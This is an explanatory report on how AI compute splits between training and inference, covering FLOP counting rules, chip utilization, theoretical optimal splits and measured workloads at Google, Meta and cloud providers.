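# How AI compute divides between training and inference, and how the division is changing

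## What counts as training and what counts as inference

Artificial intelligence runs on specialized chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), but also designs such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. These chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model by setting its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Inference runs a model with its parameters fixed, for instance to answer a question typed into ChatGPT. In this field, "compute" means both the chips' capacity and the work they do.

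Published figures for inference's share of AI compute range from less than half to nine-tenths. Some of that spread reflects real differences between companies and years, but much of it comes from people counting different things in different units, which better data alone would not fix.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research institute Epoch AI, treats training as a fixed cost, because a developer pays for it once and can copy the result onto any number of machines. It treats inference as a recurring cost that comes with every use. The technical distinction is less clear than this economic one, because developers keep updating models after release and a few methods adjust the parameters during use.

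### How the operations add up

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers to get a probability for every possible next token at each position. Comparing these probabilities with the actual next token gives an error. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the error. The update then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A large training run repeats these steps over trillions of tokens.

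Inference needs only the forward pass. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides it into two phases. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, much as they process text in training. In decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The chips keep intermediate results from prefill in a key-value cache so that they don't have to reprocess the prompt for each new token.

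The usual unit for all this is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, has a clear derivation of the standard counts. Take a layer with *n* parameters and one token passing through it. In the forward pass each parameter enters one multiplication and one addition, so the layer costs 2*n* FLOP. The backward pass contains two calculations of the same size, one for how the error depends on the layer's inputs and one for how it depends on the layer's parameters. That adds 4*n* and brings the total to 6*n*. OpenAI's researchers had used the same count for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Hence the two rules of thumb:

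- training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens read and written

The word "active" matters because many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a fraction of their parameters. Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters, but only 23.4 billion of them are active for any one token, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Counting all the parameters would overstate its compute by a factor of about 21. Counting only the active ones gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens.

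Both rules leave out most of the compute used by attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, and this compute grows with the length of the text. The GPT-3 researchers could ignore it because it typically made up less than 10% of the total for the models of the time. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for it. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with 32 layers and 32 attention heads of width 128, this term adds about 3.5% to the inference rule's estimate at a context length of 1,000 tokens and 28% at 8,000. At 128,000 tokens, attention uses more than four times as much compute as everything else. The inference rule's factor of 2 is therefore accurate enough for short chats but can be far too low for an agent that carries a whole codebase in its context.

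### Utilization

A second way to estimate compute starts from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method from developers who must report training compute under the EU's AI Act. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their theoretical peak speed, and their utilization, which is the fraction of that peak actually achieved.

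Beam's training compute can be estimated from hardware use and checked against the estimate from parameters and tokens. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days. Each chip had a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, utilization averaged 18%, and 77% of the time went to steps kept in the final model. Multiplying these figures gives about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 8% above the estimate from parameters and tokens. That difference is within the 30% error the Commission allows.

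So a large, carefully engineered training run achieved less than a fifth of its chips' theoretical peak performance. Decode can achieve a far smaller share. The chips must read the model's parameters from memory for each new token, and if each parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, they perform one operation per byte read. An H100, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a standard for comparison, can perform a few hundred operations in the time it takes to read a byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how memory speed therefore limits decode and leaves the arithmetic units idle.

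Operators recover some of the loss by batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that utilization for an audio model, Bagpiper, on a single H100 was about 0.1% with a simple sequential program and just under 10% with batching.

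The evidence is mixed on whether inference has lower utilization than training. Ding and colleagues measured inference utilization of 8.6% to 28.4% for two small language models, depending on the model and the serving software. This was higher than in their training workloads, which still needed tuning. Beam's utilization fell to 7.7% when Reflection trained it on very long texts, though part of the drop is an artifact of a count that omits attention. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that involves a lot of inference. They give 5–20% for that stage in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix, which suggests that these numbers are rough.

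The term "utilization" can mislead in two other ways. Monitoring software often displays a "GPU utilization" figure that can stay high while the chip waits for memory and performs few floating-point operations, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out. Utilization measured against a chip's peak speed also depends on which numerical precision is used for the peak. An H100's peak is about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so the same work can count as 20% utilization or as 10%.

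### Serving, research and the final run

The everyday meaning of "training" is too broad. Denain and Wu object to dividing AI compute into just training and inference, because the run that produces a released model comes at the end of a long process of experiments, data generation and work on models that are never released. This report therefore distinguishes that final run from the work that precedes it.

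Research compute is all the compute a company uses to develop models. It includes the final training run, which produces the released version. Epoch AI does not count the "derisking" runs that prepare for the final run as part of it. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over slightly later periods.

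Serving compute is inference that answers users and customers. Internal inference is also technically inference, since it uses only forward passes, but it is done for research. For example, a model may write synthetic training data or generate the practice attempts (rollouts) that are scored in reinforcement learning. Internal inference counts as research compute here because its purpose is to produce a better model. Unless a source defines it otherwise, the inference share is serving compute divided by the sum of serving and research compute.

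### One company, four answers

Even with the categories settled, the unit still matters. Suppose a small company rents 1,000 identical chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and assigns 400 to research and 600 to serving. The research chips average 30% utilization and the serving chips, busy mostly with decode, 10%. Research needs a tightly networked cluster at short notice and costs $3.00 per chip-hour; the serving chips came on a long contract at $1.50. Each chip would draw one kilowatt at full power, and the research chips average 90% of that, the serving chips 60%. In one hour:

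| Unit | Research | Serving | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 4.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 33% |
| Dollars | $1,200 | $900 | 43% |
| Electricity | 360 kWh | 360 kWh | 50% |
| Chip-hours | 400 | 600 | 60% |

The company is invented, but its assumptions are plausible. The two prices are the ends of the range that Denain and Wu use. *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that prefill draws high power for a short time, while decode draws lower power over many steps. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) reports that Nvidia's A100 and H100 drew roughly 50–60% of their rated power in decode. The gap between the two phases depends on the hardware. AMD's MI300 drew 80% in decode, and Cerebras's very large chip drew its full rated power in both phases, so the electricity row would differ for that chip.

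The choice of categories can change inference's share more than the choice of unit does. If 100 of the research chips run internal inference and an analyst counts them as inference, the share of chip-hours rises from 60% to 70%. If the analyst instead compares serving with only the final training run, and that run uses a tenth of the research chips (40), the share is 600 out of 640, or 94%.

Comparisons in dollars and in power also disagree for real companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. But according to an OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of that year, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9. Epoch AI's suggested reasons include that Anthropic's growth came late in the year, that its chips are cheaper, and that they need more power for the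 same work. None of these reasons concerns the division between research and serving, but the same discrepancy will affect any estimate of that division that measures one in dollars and the other in power.

Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converts chip counts to H100-equivalents using peak 8-bit speed, which makes one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips worth about 2.5 H100s. This measures capacity, but not how heavily the chips are used or the memory speed that decode depends on.

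### One model, one company, the world

For a single model, the comparison is between the compute used to make it and all the compute used to run it until it is retired. The ratio of inference to training compute starts at zero on release day and can only grow, so it means little without a stated period of use.

For a company, the figure normally covers a year's spending or a fleet of chips on a given date, with several models in service and others in development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes from reported figures that OpenAI's compute in 2025 divided roughly evenly between research and serving. Which compute to count as a company's is also debatable. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's high estimate of that compute equals about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Including it, all of it inference, would raise an inference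 share of 50% to 60%.

A worldwide figure also covers chips outside the frontier labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest includes chips running the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements, and chips used by smaller developers and by firms that serve open-weight models they did not train. Those last firms may use nearly all their compute for inference. OpenAI could therefore split its compute evenly between training and inference while inference takes a large majority worldwide, so neither figure can substitute for the other.

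### Questions to put to a percentage

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the influential claim that most AI compute now goes to inference. The paper mentions further reasons elsewhere, but the number in the footnote is an estimate by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, that inference makes up 90% of its workload.

Sastry and colleagues may well have been right about the majority, but the 90% figure cannot establish it. The footnote does not specify whether "workload" includes customers' experiments. It also gives no unit, and the invented company above shows how far the choice of unit alone can change a result. Finally, the figure describes one cloud provider and its customers, while the claim concerns all AI compute.

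The year a percentage describes matters more here than in most statistics. The estimate above comes by way of a 2021 paper, which predates ChatGPT. Other percentages, such as the widely quoted two-thirds, are forecasts. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the larger part of it still went to research in 2024, a year before the even split.

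## The theory of the best split between training and inference

There is a theoretical reason to expect a roughly even split like OpenAI's in 2025, though that split may be a coincidence. A developer can use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for each answer, or use more on each answer to reduce the training needed. A company that can make these trades should not let either share become very small, because a slight increase in the small share could then replace a large amount of compute in the other.

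### Training a smaller model for longer

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, worked out how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute. They found that the number of parameters and the number of training tokens should grow in about equal proportion. Practitioners remember this as 20 tokens per parameter and call it the Chinchilla rule, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained with it. Behind the rule is a formula fitted to more than 400 training runs:

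loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data.

The rule ignores everything that happens after release. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem around: they fixed the loss and looked for the model that reaches it with the least compute over its lifetime. With the usual rules of thumb for FLOP, the quantity to minimize is

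6 × *N* × training tokens + 2 × *N* × inference tokens

A smaller model makes both terms cheaper per token, but it needs more training tokens to reach the same loss. The equations have no general closed solution, so the researchers solved them numerically. One of their cases is a model as good as a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that will process 5 trillion tokens for its users:

| | Chinchilla-style model | Model with lowest total |
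|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 16.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 3.27 trillion |
| Training FLOP | 2.8 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Inference FLOP | 3.0 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Total FLOP | 5.8 × 10²³ | 4.9 × 10²³ |
| Inference's part of the total | 52% | 34% |

The smaller model takes 15% more compute to train and 45% less to run, which saves 16% overall. The Chinchilla-style model here is trained on 52 tokens per parameter rather than the rule-of-thumb 20, because the fitted formula departs from that rule at this size. If expected use doubles to 10 trillion tokens, the best model shrinks to 13.6 billion parameters and the saving grows to 28%. Inference would then take 43% of lifetime compute, compared with 68% for the Chinchilla-style model. Rising demand still moves the split toward inference, but much less than it would if developers kept model size fixed.

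Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, calculate that small departures from the Chinchilla optimum barely matter, while large ones can waste most of the training compute. By the fitted formula, a model with fewer than about 3 billion parameters could never match the 30-billion-parameter model, however much text it was trained on, because the penalty for its size alone would exceed the permitted loss.

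Counting FLOP understates the incentive to shrink the model, because decode uses so little of a chip's capacity. When Sardana and colleagues repeat the calculation in dollars, they assume 50% utilization in training and prefill but only 1% in decode. For the same 5 trillion inference tokens, the cheapest model now has only 8.6 billion parameters, trained on 12.1 trillion tokens, and costs 58% less over its lifetime than the Chinchilla-style one. Inference makes up about two-thirds of its lifetime cost, compared with over nine-tenths for the Chinchilla-style model. A utilization of 1% is pessimistic for a busy service with good batching, so the best size in practice probably lies between the FLOP-based and dollar-based answers.

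The calculation also applies the formula far outside the range where Hoffmann's team had tested it. Sardana and colleagues tested a wider range by training 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, with 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling as the number of tokens per parameter rose, but only the smallest model went beyond 1,000, and the 8.6-billion-parameter model in the dollar calculation would need about 1,400. They also found that formulas fitted only to ordinary training runs overestimate the benefit of very long ones, which suggests that the best model is somewhat larger than the calculation indicates.

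Developers have still moved in the predicted direction, toward smaller models trained on more data. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared models' sizes with those the Chinchilla formula prescribes for their training compute, and found the ratio of actual to prescribed size falling by about 42% a year.

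### Other ways to trade

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared five techniques, including longer training, in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, a report for Epoch AI. Some techniques use more training compute to reduce inference compute, and others do the reverse. The ranges below are the largest trade-offs they thought possible, as listed in Ege Erdil's later Epoch AI article, *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

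| Technique | Orders of magnitude of training compute | Orders of magnitude of inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model for longer | 1.2 more (16×) | 0.7 less (5×) |
| Pruning: removing parameters that matter little | about 1 more (10×) | about 1 less (10×) |
| Tree search: exploring possible moves before choosing one | 1.6 less (40×) | 1.6 more (40×) |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 1 less (10×) | 1.45 more (28×) |
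| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 less (1,000×) | 6 more (1,000,000×) |

The fifth technique, chain of thought, has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Villalobos and Atkinson could not quantify it, because in 2023 a model either used it or did not. In repeated sampling, the model produces many answers and a checker picks one. The very wide range in the last row applies only where checking takes almost no compute, as with formal proofs or programs that have to pass automatic tests.

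As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of either training or inference compute, in exchange for an increase of somewhat more than one order of magnitude in the other. They thought combining techniques could save two or three orders of magnitude. The savings do not simply add up, because some techniques overlap. Pruning and longer training, for example, both work by making the model smaller.

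*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gave an early direct measurement of the trade-off between training and inference compute. Jones trained about 200 small networks to play the board game Hex using AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself, then varied how many positions the trained networks could search before each move, from 1 to 512. Ten times more training compute allowed about fifteen times less search at the same playing strength, down to the minimum of one position. The result surprised Jones, who had thought that search took much less compute than training and had not expected one to replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation afterwards was that search only has to solve the position on the board, while training has to improve play across all positions.

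The philosopher Toby Ord gives a similar rate in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, where he says that ten times more inference on a task is often equivalent to three to ten times more pretraining. He bases this figure on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson, so it is not a third measurement.

### Why the two budgets should be similar

Erdil starts from a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Large models at the time trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and each took about three times as much compute as a token in inference. Training and inference therefore used similar amounts of compute per year, which seemed an odd coincidence.

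Erdil first considers a lab that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If using ten times more compute for training cuts the inference needed for the same quality to a tenth, the lab can use 10 units for each, and its total falls from 101 units to 20.

The general result takes only a few lines. Suppose quality depends on *T*^*a* × *I*^*b*, where *T* is training compute, *I* is inference compute, and the exponents measure how strongly quality responds to each. One extra unit of training raises quality by a fraction *a*/*T*, and one extra unit of inference raises it by *b*/*I*. If the first fraction were larger, the lab could move a unit from inference to training and get better quality for the same money. At the lowest total cost *T* + *I* the two must be equal, so

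*I*/*T* = *b*/*a*

and inference's part of the total is *b*/(*a* + *b*). If one order of magnitude of training replaces exactly one of inference, the exponents are equal and each side gets half. Jones's rate of ten to fifteen gives inference 46%. Among the trades in the table, longer training gives it 63% and repeated sampling with cheap checking 33%. For the two budgets to differ tenfold, one order of magnitude on one side would have to replace ten on the other, and Erdil finds no evidence of anything so lopsided.

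Small departures from the best split also make little difference. With equal exponents, a lab that puts 70% of its compute into either training or inference needs only 9% more total compute to reach the same quality. The extra compute rises to 25% at an 80% share and 67% at a 90% share. The argument therefore helps rule out extreme splits but gives little basis for choosing between an inference share of 40% and one of 60%.

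The formula also implies that the best split doesn't depend on demand. If the exponents are equal and the number of requests doubles, the cheapest response is to raise both budgets by 41% and use 29% less inference per request. The best split of spending stays the same whatever the price of each kind of compute. If a unit of inference compute costs three times as much as a unit of training compute, the lab should buy fewer units of inference, but the division of dollars stays at *b*/*a*, so an even split in dollars can be very uneven in FLOP.

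### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that the exchange rate stays constant however far a lab trades. Sardana's calculation shows otherwise, since each further cut in model size requires more extra training compute than the last. Erdil concedes that the known trades may "run out of steam". A lab that has pushed every technique for saving inference to its limit may be able to do little more, even if inference still dominates. Erdil replies that the trade only needs to hold near the lab's actual position. This is correct, but then the formula has to use the rate at that position, and measurements on Hex or on small models are a weak guide to it.

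Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, later used the same trade in a model of economic growth. They made output proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*, with *c* around 1, which again implies similar budgets for training and inference. They accept that real trades usually span only a few orders of magnitude and must eventually fail, if only because no model can produce an original token for less than about one FLOP. In the mathematical model in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), training improves the first attempt and also makes repeated attempts more productive. A developer who assumes a fixed rate would therefore train too little, until that extra benefit levels off.

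Erdil's model assumes that developers know exactly how much customers will use a model, which Erdil acknowledges is false. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that a company commits to its data centers in advance, and demand then determines how much compute is left for research. If customers want more than expected, research gets less. The split in a given year may therefore reflect an error in forecasting demand as much as the company's plan.

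Amodei also expects both training and inference to get a substantial share of compute, for a reason close to Erdil's. Returns to training are roughly logarithmic, so each extra billion dollars buys less improvement than the one before. Diminishing returns make extreme splits unattractive but do not alone determine the best split, and the 50% in Amodei's examples is only an illustration.

When a lab is growing, its annual split between training and inference can also differ from the split over each model's lifetime. In one of Amodei's invented examples, a model costs $1 billion to train one year and $1 billion to run the next, an even split over its lifetime. But in the second year the company also spends $10 billion training a successor, so inference makes up only 9% of that year's compute spending. A fast-growing lab can therefore follow Erdil's rule for every model and still spend far more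 on training than on inference each year. The simple formula doesn't account for this growth, but economic models such as *GATE* can, because they calculate the division of compute over many years.

The most serious gap in Erdil's article is that it counts only training runs as training. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs accounted for about a tenth of its research compute spending in 2024. If OpenAI's inference spending only matched its spending on those runs, inference would make up about 9% of its compute spending, far from the even split that Epoch AI estimates for 2025.

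Erdil does not discuss experiments, but the argument can still hold if every dollar of final training requires a fixed number of dollars of experiments. Experiments would then raise the price of training, and total research spending should match serving spending. It is unclear whether the ratio is fixed. Among Denain and Wu's three companies, the share of research spending that went to final runs varied by more than a factor of two. An experiment can also improve several later models, or teach competitors something they would otherwise have to test themselves. The exchange rates above come from training runs, so they cannot show how much inference a good experiment saves.

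### Newer measurements of the exchange rate

Work on language models since 2024 still puts the typical rate close to Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate, but it also shows how much the rate depends on the task and on how heavily people will use the model.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, compared a small model with one about 14 times larger at equal total compute. The compute saved in pretraining the small model can go to extra inference, and the fewer tokens the model processes in use, the more extra compute is available for each. By their formula, a small model that processes as many tokens in use as in pretraining can use 53 times its normal inference compute before its total compute matches the larger model's. The multiple is about 400 with a tenth of that use and 18 with ten times as much.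 Extra inference generally gave better results when the model would process fewer tokens in use than in pretraining. With heavier use, the advantage shifted toward a larger model. Shifts of this kind keep both the training and inference budgets from dwindling.

Longer training and repeated sampling also work well together. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 106 models and gave each the same inference budget, so smaller models could make more attempts. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, a 37-million-parameter model trained far past the Chinchilla rule got at least one attempt right 49.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the best Chinchilla-style model, which had 455 million parameters. The small model had about 27 attempts and the larger one had two. Achieving these scores in practice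 would require a way to recognize the right answer. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters. They also fixed the training and inference budgets separately, so their results show how to use a given split better, but not what the split should be.

Training a larger model can be a better use of compute than teaching a model to reason. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared ordinary models with ones trained to imitate written reasoning. At equal training compute, a larger ordinary model did better on most tasks. The reasoning models did nearly as well on open-ended questions, but their answers were about seven times as long.

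Ruiloba Portilla's analysis of published benchmark results comes closest to repeating the 2023 estimate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.16 orders of magnitude. This factor is almost the same as Jones's result for Hex.

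The agreement is less exact than it looks because the comparison is in tokens, not FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have about a third of the parameters, so each token would take about a third as much compute. The smaller model would then need only about 4.5 times as much inference compute, and Erdil's formula would give inference 60% of the total instead of 46%. The comparison also averages the ten best models in each group, which differ in many ways besides training compute.

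The same analysis shows that the rate varies between tasks. OpenAI released its open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, having used nine times as much compute to train the larger one. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, so more inference could not replace training indefinitely.

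Reinforcement learning may have its own exchange rate with inference. From the charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, Ord estimated that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more inference. If all training worked that way, the formula would allocate two-thirds of total compute to inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) casts doubt on the estimate because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. It also cites smaller experiments in which a better algorithm more than doubled the rate of improvement from reinforcement learning. Doubling o1's rate of improvement would return the exchange rate to one for one and the implied split to half and half.

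## Measured workloads at Google and Meta before large language models

In 2022 Google and Meta each published measurements of how their own data centers divided machine-learning work. Inference took about 60% of machine-learning energy at Google and 70% of machine-learning power capacity at Meta. Both figures predate ChatGPT. At the time, the companies' models mainly ranked search results, chose posts and advertisements, recognized speech and translated text. The figures are unusually direct evidence because the companies could inspect their own machines instead of inferring the split from spending.

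### A chip built for inference

Google's engineers had discussed special-purpose chips since 2006, but the few programs that could have used them ran on spare data center capacity at almost no cost. That changed in 2013, when Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognized their speech would require it to double its data centers. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the inference chip that Google then designed, built and deployed in 15 months.

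This first TPU was for inference only, and Google bought ordinary GPUs for training. Virtually all training at the time used floating-point numbers, but the TPU multiplied 8-bit integers, which are precise enough to run most trained networks. A strict count of floating-point operations (FLOP) would therefore miss most of the chip's work.

Six applications made up 95% of the TPU workload in July 2016, and their networks were small, with between 5 million and 100 million parameters each. The applications included RankBrain, which was part of Google's search ranking, and part of Google's translation system. The 2013 projection was a forecast of demand, so it doesn't show how compute was divided between training and inference, but it explains why a company would design its first AI chip for inference.

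### Google's three weeks in April

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, reconstructed Google's energy use for one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. They counted all the TPUs and GPUs in its data centers, along with the attached servers and network equipment, and distinguished training runs from inference runs. For inference that ran on ordinary processors (CPUs), they used Google's profiling software to measure the CPU time spent in inference libraries, then converted that time to energy using power sensors in the servers.

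Inference used about three-fifths of Google's machine-learning energy and training about two-fifths, a split that *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) reports for each of the three years. Machine learning as a whole took 10–15% of Google's energy. Google used 15.4 terawatt-hours in 2020, so inference would have used roughly 0.9 to 1.4 terawatt-hours that year and training 0.6 to 0.9.

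Large language models accounted for a tiny part of Google's training energy. Google's GLaM, which Patterson and colleagues call the largest language model trained in 2021, needed 456 megawatt-hours, less than a thousandth of the energy Google would use for training in a year at its 2020 rate. Most of the 40% that went to training must have been spent on many other runs.

The researchers warn that their total is probably too high. Some of the inference libraries also serve other programs, and the count may include some CPUs twice. Both errors would mostly inflate inference, since nearly all training ran on TPUs and GPUs. Only large errors would change inference's share much. If a tenth of the total were CPU work wrongly counted as inference, the true share would be 56%.

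Google sorted runs by type, not by purpose, which is a bigger problem for comparisons with later figures. The total covers research, development and testing as well as products, so the inference share includes Google's internal use. Serving users therefore probably used somewhat less than 60% of the energy, but the difference can't be calculated from the published data.

Google's machine-learning use grew over these years while the split between training and inference stayed about the same. This fits Erdil's argument that the best split does not depend on demand, but the support is weak because the published fractions are rounded and cover only three weeks. Budgets may also have contributed, since Patterson and colleagues suggest them as one reason machine learning's share of Google's energy held steady.

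Machine learning's share of Google's computing also depends on the unit of measurement. It took at most 15% of the company's energy but 70–80% of its floating-point computing. Specialized chips do arithmetic very efficiently, and much of the energy in computing goes to moving data. By Patterson and colleagues' figures, one read from main memory takes about 6,000 times the energy of a 16-bit operation.

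### Two splits at Meta

In *Sustainable AI*, Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues published several splits for Meta. The best known is 10:20:70, which is roughly how the AI fleet's power capacity was divided among experimentation, training and inference. For a single recommendation model, RM1, inference used only 40% of the energy when they included the storage and preparation of its data. They also compared carbon emissions from running six production models, which they calculated from measured energy.

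| What was measured | Data handling | Experiments and training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity, whole AI fleet | not included | 30% | 70% |
| Energy, RM1 | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Energy, RM1 without data handling | not included | 42% | 58% |
| Emissions, five recommendation models | not included | about half | about half |
| Emissions, translation model | not included | 35% | 65% |

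The third row, recalculated from the second, shows that data handling accounts for more than half of the gap between 40% and 70%. Recommendation models learn from enormous records of user behavior, and for some of them, supplying the data takes more power than the training itself. Most of that data goes to training. If all data handling counted as training, RM1's split would be 60:40 in favor of training, the reverse of Google's.

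RM1 being an unusual model cannot fully explain the rest of the gap. The six models account for the vast majority of Meta's inference compute, but inference produced at most about 65% of any one model's emissions, so no mixture of the six could reach 70%.

The difference between capacity and use is probably part of the explanation. A company reserves power capacity for its machines whether or not they are busy, and it must reserve enough for inference at the busiest hour. Meta could free up to 25% of its web servers at quiet times for other work, including training. If inference servers followed a similar daily pattern, the capacity figure for inference would include machines that were idle or doing other work for part of the day. This cannot fully explain the difference, because most research experiments also used their GPUs at only 30–50%.

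The two calculations also cover different periods. For the six models, Wu and colleagues counted only the inference during each model's offline training period. A model that stayed in service longer would have a higher inference share, unless Meta kept retraining it.

The 70% figure is useful for estimating how much power a company must provide for inference, and the energy figures are better for estimating how much inference work it does, though neither measures FLOP.

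### Small training runs and trillions of predictions

Inference could outweigh training in these fleets because a typical training run was small and the resulting model was in constant use. Half of Meta's production training runs took less than 3 GPU-days (one GPU working for three days), and 99% took less than 125. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 405 GPU-years, about 50,000 times the median Meta run, ignoring differences between chips. Meta's models made trillions of predictions a day.

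By the rules of thumb for FLOP, a model's inference compute equals its training compute once it has made three predictions for every training example. If a model trains once on 10 billion examples and then makes 10 billion predictions a day, inference matches training after three days and makes up 99% of the model's total compute after a year.

Retraining keeps inference's share from rising that high. If a model learns from one new example for every three predictions it makes, training continues to use as much compute as inference. Recommendation models come close to this because users' tastes and the available posts keep changing, and every click provides new data. Meta updated these models continuously and retrained the models behind its search service every hour. It retrained its translation models only weekly, which may be why inference took a larger share of their compute.

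Training runs that each use little compute can therefore use a lot in total. Wu and colleagues estimate that the average training task at Meta, including experiments and repeated runs, caused about a third of the emissions of training GPT-3.

Training also seems to have been growing faster than inference at Meta before language models became dominant. *Deep Learning Training in Facebook Data Centers* (2020) reports that the number of distributed training jobs grew up to sevenfold. Wu and colleagues later estimated that training capacity grew 2.9-fold in a year and a half, and inference capacity 2.5-fold, apparently over three years.

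### Where the 80 to 90 percent figures came from

Amazon and Nvidia gave much higher numbers at about the same time. In a press release announcing 13 machine-learning products, Amazon (2018) said that customers running machine learning in production spend nine dollars on inference for every dollar on training. It gave no data or method for this figure, which it used to promote Elastic Inference, a service it said would cut the cost of inference by up to 75%.

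Nvidia's figure has even less support. AIwire's *AWS Upgrades its GPU-Backed AI Inference Platform* (2019) quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, calling inference "the big market". The reporter then gives the estimate, in their own words and without a source, that inference accounts for 80 to 90 percent of the cost of machine learning at scale. This article also covered a product launch, in this case of an Amazon cloud service using an Nvidia chip designed for inference.

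According to a later AWS blog post, *Increasing performance and reducing the cost of MXNet inference*, inference could account for "as much as 90%" of an application's compute costs, partly because customers were renting GPUs designed for training. A training job processes hundreds of examples together, but most inference handled one input at a time and left much of the GPU idle. The 90% was thus an upper figure for inference's share of a customer's compute bill, and some of that bill paid for unused capacity.

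The post's own test shows how much waste there could be. Classifying 100,000 images as hot dogs or not hot dogs cost $13.68 on an older GPU server and $1.11 on a newer one with optimized software.

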